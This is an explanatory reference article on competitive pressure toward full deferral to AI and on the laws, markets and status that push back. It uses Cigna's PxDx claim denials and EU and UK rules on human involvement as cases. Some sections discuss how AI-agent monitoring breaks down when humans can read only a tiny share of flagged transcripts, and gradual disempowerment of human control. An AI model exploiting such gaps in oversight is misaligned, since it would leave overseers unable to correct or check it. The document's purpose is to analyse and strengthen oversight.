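# Demand for authentic human judgment as a counterforce to full deferral to AI

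## What full deferral means and what could hold it back

Full deferral to AI means adopting an AI system's judgment in every case, so that a person's own thinking no longer affects the result. A bank that grants or refuses each loan exactly as its software recommends has deferred fully, even if an employee signs the letter. People have long deferred to machines in narrow matters; hardly anyone checks a calculator, for example. AI systems now offer judgments on a much wider range of questions, including whom to lend to, how to treat a patient and which experiment to run next.

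If AI judgment is better, faster and cheaper than human judgment, competition rewards whoever relies on it completely. Three kinds of demand counter this pressure: laws that require a person to make a decision and be accountable for it, buyers who pay more for human work, and the status that people attach to unaided skill. All three can keep people using their own judgment, but a firm can sometimes satisfy them with something that only looks like human judgment.

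### Why competition favours deferral

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition could slowly erode human influence without a machine revolt. As AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resources, firms face pressure to hand over authority as well as labour. A firm that keeps strict human oversight works more slowly and spends more, perhaps until it can no longer compete. Decision-makers who resist eventually lose their place to those who don't, so the process can run to completion even if nobody wants the result.

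Three hypothetical lenders show how the pressure works. Each decides 10,000 small loan applications a month with the same AI system, which costs 10 cents per decision and gets 2% of decisions wrong. Each wrong decision costs the lender $100. Alder has an employee review every decision, at $5 per review. Its reviewers catch 60% of the system's errors and wrongly overturn one correct decision in 200. Birch reviews no decisions. Cedar reviews only the 500 applications on which the system is least confident, which contain three quarters of the errors. The table gives the monthly results at the starting error rate and after the system improves.

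| Lender | AI wrong in 2% of cases | AI wrong in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder (checks all) | 129 wrong decisions, $63,900 | 70 wrong decisions, $58,000 |
| Birch (checks none) | 200 wrong decisions, $21,000 | 50 wrong decisions, $6,000 |
| Cedar (checks 500) | 112 wrong decisions, $14,700 | 30 wrong decisions, $6,500 |

At the start, Alder spends $50,000 on reviews that prevent $7,100 in errors. The reviews would pay for themselves only if a wrong decision cost more than about $700. After the system improves, Alder's reviewers catch 30 errors and create about 50 new ones, so Alder is less accurate than Birch and would lose money on the reviews even if its reviewers worked for free.

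Cedar complicates the competitive argument. While the system errs in 2% of cases, a little targeted human judgment does better than both alternatives. Once the rate falls to 0.5%, Cedar still makes the fewest mistakes, but it costs about $500 a month more than Birch, and a rival competing on price would drop even the targeted check. When that happens depends on what an error costs and how well the system can flag its doubtful cases, and it may be a long way off where a single mistake can kill someone.

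An agreement among the lenders to keep checking might not hold. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of firms that replace workers with AI, automating is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, so no voluntary agreement to hold back enforces itself. The model is deliberately simple (one sector, one period, identical firms) and concerns layoffs, but the same logic applies wherever a firm gains by dropping a check regardless of what its rivals do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing costs. The cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the output depends on human time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way. Past some point a firm gains by deploying unverified AI work, because it keeps the savings while other people bear part of the risk.

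The most detailed figures on how much work AI now does come from AI companies reporting on their own work. Anthropic, which develops and sells the AI model Claude, stated in its stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution" and that no outside party has verified the internal records behind the number.

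*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research work into execution, review and decision-making. AI has taken on more of the execution, such as writing code, than of the other two. In review, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. AI has taken on the least in decision-making, where people still set the broad direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier, but "leads" here means that it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. This human involvement slows the work. The paper cites a figure that Claude's working sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

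Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides some evidence on judgment itself. The company collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that moment, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the human's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments where the human had room to improve, these results can't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers in general. A Claude judging other Claudes is also hardly neutral. The rise over five months is more informative than either win rate.

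Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the competitive argument on the grounds that Kulveit and his co-authors model only feedback that reinforces the trend. They leave out organised opposition, changes in how people interpret the technology, and irritation at having it pushed on them, so society in their model slides towards catastrophe without a serious fight. This criticism of the model seems right, though Jedlička's historical analogies don't show how strong the resistance would be. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to weaken it in politics and culture. That leaves the question of which forms of resistance have a durable basis.

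### Three kinds of demand that push back

A legal requirement changes the incentive to drop human checks. The usual form is human sign-off, in which a named person must approve a decision before it takes effect. If the law required sign-off on every refused loan, Birch would have to hire reviewers or leave the market, and Alder would no longer lose business for having them. Unlike good intentions, a law binds every competitor in a jurisdiction. Some laws require more than a signature. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what the European Union's AI Act calls for in human oversight, including the ability to interpret a system's outputs, to override or disregard them, and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An inspector can quickly confirm that someone signed, but it is much harder to establish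 whether that person thought about the case.

Buyers' preferences work through revenue. The human-made premium is the extra amount people pay for something because they believe a person made it. Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human being involved. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect part of the remaining value of human work to rest on status and human connection once machine output is abundant. But the premium depends on a belief that the buyer often cannot test. Economists use the term "credence good" for something with a quality that the buyer cannot check even after using it. For example, a reader can finish a novel without knowing whether a person wrote it.

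People earn status for how they do something as well as for the result. Chess spectators want to see what a person can do unaided, and a far stronger machine is no substitute for that. This makes status look like the sturdiest of the three. It also applies to the fewest tasks, because people don't win admiration for assessing small loans without a computer. A competitor who wants the admiration more than the skill has a reason to use a machine secretly.

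### What counts as taking part

Genuine participation means that a person's own thinking changes the result in some cases. A natural measure is counterfactual influence, the share of cases in which the result would differ if the person were absent and the machine's answer stood. When the AI erred in 2% of cases, Alder's reviewers changed 169 decisions in 10,000 (120 for the better, 49 for the worse), an influence of 1.7%. After the system improved, they changed about 80, or 0.8%, although they worked just as hard.

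The measure needs some care. It records whether a person matters, and a reviewer who overturned loans by tossing a coin would score highly without thinking at all. A low score is no proof of laziness either, since a diligent reviewer of a nearly perfect system will agree with it nearly always. Influence can also enter earlier, when someone chooses the goal or writes the lending policy, and an audit of final approvals would miss it. (In a merged human-AI mind, even the idea of removing the person and looking again becomes unclear.)

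One way to check whether reviewers are diligent is to plant mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report what share of deliberately flawed proposals their human decision-makers override. The US Transportation Security Administration already runs a similar test, projecting fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds and counting how many they spot. Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the people who review AI agents at the leading companies. They caution that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

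A person can have this kind of influence only under certain conditions, and the first is having enough time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how scrutiny declines when AI agents produce work faster than people can read it. Repeated requests for approval tire reviewers, who start approving by reflex and eventually disengage. A reviewer who reads 50 transcripts a week would need almost two years to get through a single incident that raised 5,000 flags.

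The information a person has matters as much, and it depends on when they are involved in the process. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves only an AI agent's high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in the details of a later step. It recommends measuring what overseers detect and how well they intervene, because an approval button is weak evidence of effective oversight.

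A reliable AI makes competence harder to keep because it takes away the practice that maintains it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) calls this a "reliability paradox". In its basic model, people learn from the AI's failures and lose skill on cases they leave to it. To keep their skill steady, they must work a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If learning and forgetting are equally fast, that share is 91% when the AI fails in one case in ten, and 99% when it fails in one in a hundred. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, and the paradox would disappear if checking a correct answer taught as much as diagnosing a wrong one. Still, a firm that bought an AI system to save labour is unlikely to have its staff work nine cases in ten without it.

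The reviewer also needs authority to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts authority as real only if overriding the system does not hurt the reviewer's career, which rules out judging reviewers by how many cases they clear in an hour. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that lacking this authority changes how people see their own role. Participants who oversaw a drone with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than participants who had a choice. A law that holds reviewers responsible without giving them this authority provides very little oversight, although it does identify someone to blame.

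Time, information, competence and authority make genuine participation possible, but the person still has to want to use them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines an effective overseer as someone with causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and "fitting intentions".

Human participation can be apparent rather than genuine in two ways. In passive approval, a real person adopts the machine's answer without judging it. If Alder's reviewers clicked "approve" on every file, they would have no influence on the decisions, but the payroll, signatures and audit trail would stay the same. Nobody need have lied, and Alder's managers might sincerely believe that people review their loans. A false claim of human work presents something a machine did as a person's judgment or creation. Birch would make such a claim if it printed "reviewed by a loan officer"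 on letters that no officer had seen. Evidence of how the work was done, such as drafts or access logs, can expose a false claim. Such evidence is much less useful for detecting passive approval, because the log will correctly show that a person opened the file and pressed the button.

### When faking pays

A simplified model, devised for this reference and not tested against data, helps show when honest human judgment survives. Let *p* be the gain from being taken as human-judged, which may be a price premium, a prize or permission to operate. Let *c* be the extra cost of real judgment and *k* the cost of faking it. A faker is exposed with probability *q*, and then loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*.

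Real judgment earns *p* − *c*, while faking it earns (1 − *q*)*p* − *qF* − *k*. Real judgment is profitable only if *c* is below *p*, and it earns more than faking only if *c* is below *q*(*p* + *F*) + *k*.

If *p* = 100, *c* = 40, *k* = 5 and *F* = 200, real judgment earns 60. Faking earns an average of 65 when the chance of exposure is 10%, but only 35 when it is 20%. The two earn the same at a little under 12%, so a modest change in the odds of getting caught can turn a market from mostly false to mostly honest, or back.

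When exposure is unlikely, a bigger premium adds little incentive to be honest. If buyers doubled *p* to 200 while exposure stayed at 10%, real judgment would earn 160 and faking 155. The extra 100 would improve the return on real judgment relative to faking by only 10, because fakers also collect the higher price unless they are caught. With no chance of exposure, the size of the premium doesn't affect the choice, and real judgment earns more only if it costs less than faking. Credence goods are close to this case. Better AI probably moves more goods towards it, because it makes imitation cheaper and harder to spot while an hour of human attention costs the same as before.

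The model leaves out a lot, including sellers who prefer to be honest. Its largest omission is passive approval. In the model, a firm that pays *c* gets real judgment, but an employer can pay a real reviewer in full and the reviewer may still approve work without judging it.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study that second bargain, between the employer and the reviewer. The reviewer can submit the AI's answer with no effort, and the employer sees only whether the final answer was right. In the simplest version, suppose that the chance of catching an error equals the reviewer's effort, and that effort costs the reviewer half its square. To get half of the errors caught, the employer must pay 5 per correct answer when the AI errs in 10% of cases, 50 when it errs in 1%, and 500 when it errs in 0.1%. Yin, Su and Li prove that any pay rule based only on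 observed accuracy needs payments that grow without limit as the AI's errors become rare.

Their remedy is again to plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them. In the same simple version, a bonus of 10 on one planted error in every twenty tasks keeps the reviewer at half effort however good the AI becomes, as long as the reviewer can't tell the planted errors from ordinary work. An employer that loses money on undetected mistakes might want to do this, but one that needs only a signature to satisfy a regulator or customer has no reason to pay for it. Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, a summary of related work by the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, warns that requiring a human in the loop without rethinking pay and accountability can create an "illusion of control".

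## Doctors who must approve health insurance denials

American health insurers pay for a treatment only if the patient's plan covers it and it was medically necessary, meaning roughly that it suited the patient's condition by accepted medical standards. They may judge necessity before the treatment (prior authorization) or after it, when the bill arrives. Because an insurer keeps the money when it refuses a claim, many states require one of its doctors to review the claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. This doctor, called a medical director, is supposed to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and apply medical expertise. The rule is a form of human sign-off, and a dispute over the large insurer Cigna has produced unusually detailed evidence of how such a rule can work in practice.

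### How PxDx worked

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, described Cigna's review system in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), drawing on internal records and interviews with former employees. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, developed the system with his team. Called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", it used a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses that justified each one. If a claim for a listed test or procedure didn't have a matching diagnosis, software marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director, who approved denials in batches with an electronic signature. A former Cigna doctor said that approving 50 denials took about ten seconds.

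Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials. His doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, in a letter signed by a medical director who had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled in his favour, and Cigna paid. The first appeal shows that a doctor can review a case individually and still make a poor decision.

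According to the internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would get through about five words in that time. The reviews took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take a week at 1.2 seconds each or about five years at five minutes each.

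Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial. It also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, without offering another.

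In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. PxDx is simple software by current standards. If the allegations are right, passive approval doesn't require an AI system that outperforms doctors, or even one that can read a medical record.

### Why Cigna automated the denials

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screened and a doctor reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Paying a small claim was cheaper than denying it. PxDx made denying these claims profitable because doctors could approve a denial in almost no time.

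In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without review. A company presentation estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review costs more than that, so under the model in the previous section, real judgment would not have been worth paying for. If regulators had insisted on a full review of each denial, Cigna might well have gone back to paying these claims automatically, which would have given patients more money without leading doctors to make any more decisions.

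A shorter review might still have been affordable. Assuming a doctor's time cost $200 an hour, five minutes would add about $17 to each denial. That would leave most of the $135 if the doctor already had the relevant records, but obtaining them could cost far more than reading them.

Cigna defends PxDx mainly by arguing that it speeds up payment, because it automatically approves routine claims with the correct diagnosis codes. The company also points out that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care because of them. Muney added that manual review would require many more doctors and that everyone benefits when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. UnitedHealthcare, another large insurer, similarly defends its own technology as a way to make fast and efficient coverage decisions.

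Speed is a much better reason to automate approvals than denials, since a patient whose insurer pays at once has little reason to want a doctor involved. It doesn't justify automating denials of the nerve test at all, because Cigna was already paying every claim for it without review. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, made the same objection to PxDx as a whole, saying the company had paid these claims before and then stopped.

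Cigna's (2024) motion to dismiss the lawsuit offers a better defence. It presents PxDx as a cheap way to identify claims that the company already had a right to refuse. On this view, people exercised medical judgment when they wrote the coverage policies and the list, and the final approval merely applied it. People can indeed influence decisions at this earlier stage. If a coverage rule depends only on two codes, a doctor who opened the file might usually reach the same answer as the software.

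But a list of codes can't account for the bone pain that led van Terheyden's doctor to order a test. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims sent to them for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Individual review is valuable mainly when a general rule gets a case wrong, and a reviewer without the patient's records is unlikely to notice the error.

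### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the version of the complaint that the court considered, six plaintiffs claimed that Cigna owed them benefits and had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, which requires those who run a plan to follow its terms. They also claimed that Cigna had violated California's Unfair Competition Law by breaking a state rule that only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the relevant clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary.

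Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* on 31 March 2025. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The 300,000 denials and the 1.2 seconds appear in the ruling as allegations taken from ProPublica's article, and the judge made no finding that either figure was correct.

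According to the complaint, Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise, because the plaintiffs themselves alleged that doctors used PxDx to issue the denials. Drozd rejected this argument. He held that even if Cigna had broad discretion to interpret its plans, it could not read them as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

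Drozd applied the same reasoning to California's rule. On the facts alleged, PxDx was denying the claims, and doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee it. The rule sets no minimum review time, but he treated the time as evidence of whether the doctors or PxDx had made the decision. A doctor's approval might therefore not count as a doctor's decision, even if the doctor was licensed and authorised to give it.

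Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the state rule, but ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance, and Drozd found that the exemption applied. He observed that Californians could no longer accept a medical decision by "anyone or anything" other than a licensed professional in return for a lower premium. Insurers subject to the rule therefore can't compete by selling cheaper plans in which software alone makes these decisions. The rule leaves a large gap, however, because state insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan.

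Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lost their other claims as well. Cigna had submitted a medical officer's declaration that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. On this point the judge did look beyond the allegations and found no genuine dispute. He also dismissed the state-law claim of a fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, because it was filed too late. The ERISA claims of three plaintiffs and the state-law claims of two survived.

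Some of these plaintiffs evidently didn't know how Cigna had decided their claims. Cigna presented evidence that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient. Rentsch acknowledged in his complaint that a 2016 denial letter had mentioned PxDx, but a patient could learn very little from that name about whether a doctor had considered the case. He said he learned what Cigna was doing only from the 2023 article.

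The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint and went ahead with the surviving claims. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) states that by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers had begun questioning its staff under oath. They coordinated this work with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*. Two named plaintiffs remained, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. How Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims remains in dispute.

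### What the newer laws require

KFF, a health policy research organisation, notes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) that insurers and hospitals are adopting AI much faster than the health system adopted electronic records, and without a substantial federal push. State legislatures have responded, and PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes a shift from general AI rules to laws specifically on coverage decisions. Diaz (2026), in *13 state healthcare AI laws to know*, also covers laws on patient consent and bias.

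The rule at issue in the Cigna case mainly specifies who may deny care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, also regulates how that person decides. It prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The licensed reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law also lets state regulators inspect the software. Washington's SB 5395 likewise specifies what the reviewer must examine.

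Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This comes closer to defining genuine participation in law, but compliance is harder to verify because an insurer's records can't directly show that a doctor's judgment was independent.

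Connecticut used its position as a large customer to set rules for insurers' use of AI. WSHU's *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans* (2026) reports that the rules cover two state-run plans with more than 270,000 members. The rules require human review of every adverse decision, audits of the AI systems' accuracy, and disclosure of the audit procedures to the state comptroller. They also forbid insurers to use AI as the "sole basis" for reducing a payment or changing a billing code without human review. That phrase alone would be easy to satisfy, since an insurer could claim that a doctor's quick approval was a second basis. The audits strengthen the rules by producing evidence about the results.

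The same concern now applies to doctors who treat patients. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes California's AB 1979, which requires licensed providers to exercise independent professional judgment when AI informs care.

The table compares the evidence an inspector could seek under each rule for insurers. The last two columns are an analysis of the rules' wording, not of how regulators enforce them.

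| Rule | Main requirement for a denial | Evidence an inspector could seek | How passive approval might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's older rule | A licensed, competent professional decides | Name, licence and specialty | A qualified doctor signs without reading |
| California SB 1120 | The reviewer considers the recommendation, history and circumstances | Records opened, time spent, the software itself | The doctor opens the file and accepts the software's answer |
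| Washington SB 5395 | The reviewer examines specified material | Records opened and time spent | The doctor opens the material without weighing it |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director reviews each case and judges independently | Batch approvals, written reasons, rate of disagreement with the software | The doctor adopts reasons that software drafted |
| Connecticut's state plan rules | A person reviews every adverse decision | Accuracy audits and the insurer's procedures | The software is accurate enough that nobody notices the lack of review |

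### How an inspector could detect passive approval

Doctors approved the PxDx denials and their names appeared on the letters, so checking for a signature and a licence would not have distinguished PxDx from careful review. Records of which files a doctor opened would be better evidence. Former employees said that PxDx reviewers saw no patient records, which would clearly breach a law like SB 1120. However, an insurer could respond by making its software open each file on the doctor's screen.

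Review time is most useful as evidence when it is extremely short. An average of 1.2 seconds practically rules out individual medical judgment, but a doctor could average five minutes without exercising any, by leaving files open while doing something else. A legal minimum would encourage doctors to do this and would waste time on simple cases. An average can also conceal a few careful reviews among thousands of instant ones, so an inspector would learn more by comparing the full distribution of times with the length and difficulty of the files.

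Better AI will make review times harder to interpret. If a system summarises a patient's records and drafts an explanation, a careful doctor might reach a sound decision in 30 seconds, but a careless one could approve the draft just as quickly. A regulator that wants to use data on doctors' reviews would also need to require insurers to keep and disclose it. Outsiders saw Cigna's monthly scorecards, which tracked how many PxDx cases each medical director handled, only because someone showed them to reporters.

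Appeals provide some evidence about the accuracy of refusals, but they cover only a small and unrepresentative share of them. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the federal health programme for older people. In 2023 these plans refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so the plans reversed about one refusal in ten. The other refusals can't all have been correct, but it doesn't follow that 80% of them were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

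For PxDx, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, the company would still have avoided paying 95% of the refused claims. An appeal process on its own therefore gives an insurer little financial reason to review claims carefully. A regulator could get better evidence by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

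Such a sample would measure whether the denials were right, not whether the insurer's doctors influenced them. The most direct evidence of influence is how often doctors refuse to approve a denial that the software recommends. ProPublica's figures don't include this rate, since the former doctors said that the spreadsheet counted only denials. If PxDx reviewers never disagreed with the software in 300,000 cases, they changed none of the outcomes. A low rate could also mean that the software was usually right, so an inspector might plant claims with obvious errors, as the previous section described for airport screeners.

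An inspector could also examine how insurers evaluate their staff. In a separate lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families accuse UnitedHealth of relying on a tool called nH Predict to cut off rehabilitation care. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built it, set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, employees had the information to disagree with the tool but could lose their jobs or standing for acting on that information. A regulator enforcing a standard of independent judgment could look for such targets without working out what anyone was thinking.

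Arizona's law and Connecticut's rules are too new to have a full year of before-and-after data. A researcher could study SB 1120 by comparing denial and reversal rates before and after January 2025, using similar plans the law doesn't cover as a control. A fall in denials could mean either that doctors had begun to overrule the software or that insurers had decided to pay small claims automatically because a real review would cost too much.

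## Laws that ask for meaningful human involvement in automated decisions

State insurance laws name the professional who must decide whether to deny care. By contrast, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles personal data. It restricts significant decisions in which no person takes part, so the restriction's reach depends on how little a person can do and still count as taking part.

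### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

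The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applications a month. If the lender admits that the refusals are automated and 3% of the applicants ask for human intervention, 300 half-hour reviews will take 150 hours. If an employee instead spends five seconds approving each refusal, the whole batch takes about 14 hours, and the lender can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count regulatory arbitrage, or rearranging a process to escape a rule, among the ways law encourages organisations to involve people.

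European data protection authorities endorsed guidelines in 2018 to try to close this gap. Under the guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidelines don't bind judges, so the courts had to settle what "solely" means.

### How the courts read Article 22

The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA sells lenders scores that predict how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while the lender made the decision.

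The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges reasoned that any other reading of the law would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would owe the applicant no explanation and the lender wouldn't have one to give.

This test measures how far the outcome depended on the machine, even if a person signed off on it, much like counterfactual influence. Like that measure, it can't distinguish a diligent loan officer who agrees with an accurate score from one who never opens a file. The difference matters little to the applicant, who needs an explanation of the score to contest the refusal in either case. The judgment doesn't specify how much reliance is "strong".

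In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of Uber's human reviewers in closing several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its software flagged suspicious activity, specialists in its risk team investigated, and two employees had to agree before it deactivated a driver. A lower court had accepted this as human decision-making in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown its employees' role to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision.

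The companion case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was mainly about software that scored drivers rather than a team of reviewers. Ola used fraud scores and earnings profiles to allocate work. The court treated this as automated decision-making and ordered the company to explain it.

The court evidently thought Uber's second signature added little. The ruling doesn't establish that Uber's employees approved passively, since they may have investigated carefully even though the company couldn't prove it. But missing evidence now counts against the company, which gives companies a reason to keep records of what their reviewers do. The rule helps only people who suspect that software decided their case and can afford to litigate, and these drivers had a union's support.

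### How regulators define meaningful involvement

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and as "effective" when it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, so these definitions are non-binding guidance.

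These definitions set a stricter standard than genuine participation, which requires only that a person's thinking affects the result. At Alder, the hypothetical lender that reviewed every loan, reviewers still changed about 80 decisions a month after the software improved, but they made more errors than they caught. Their participation was genuine, but it would not meet the EDPS's definition.

The EDPS also recommends presuming that a process is automated whenever its operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the score. Under this presumption, the officers' formal authority would not be sufficient oversight, and the police force would have to add something that made officers think critically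 about the score.

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify in regulations what qualifies.

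The same Act loosened the restriction that depends on this definition. An organisation no longer needs one of the three old justifications to automate a decision, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender therefore has less to gain than a German one from pretending that a person decided, and less reason to employ someone to decide.

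Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a more detailed audit toolkit. Its *Human review* recommends logging the decisions that reviewers override, with their reasons, and keeping caseloads small enough for reviewers to spend enough time on each case. Reviewers should have the knowledge, authority and independence to challenge the system. One optional check is "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies misleading information to test whether its reviewers' input is meaningful. The toolkit isn't the statutory test, but an organisation that followed it would have much of the evidence that Uber lacked.

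### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The GDPR regulates decisions, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that help to make them. Its high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants or scores credit, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

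- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border work. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

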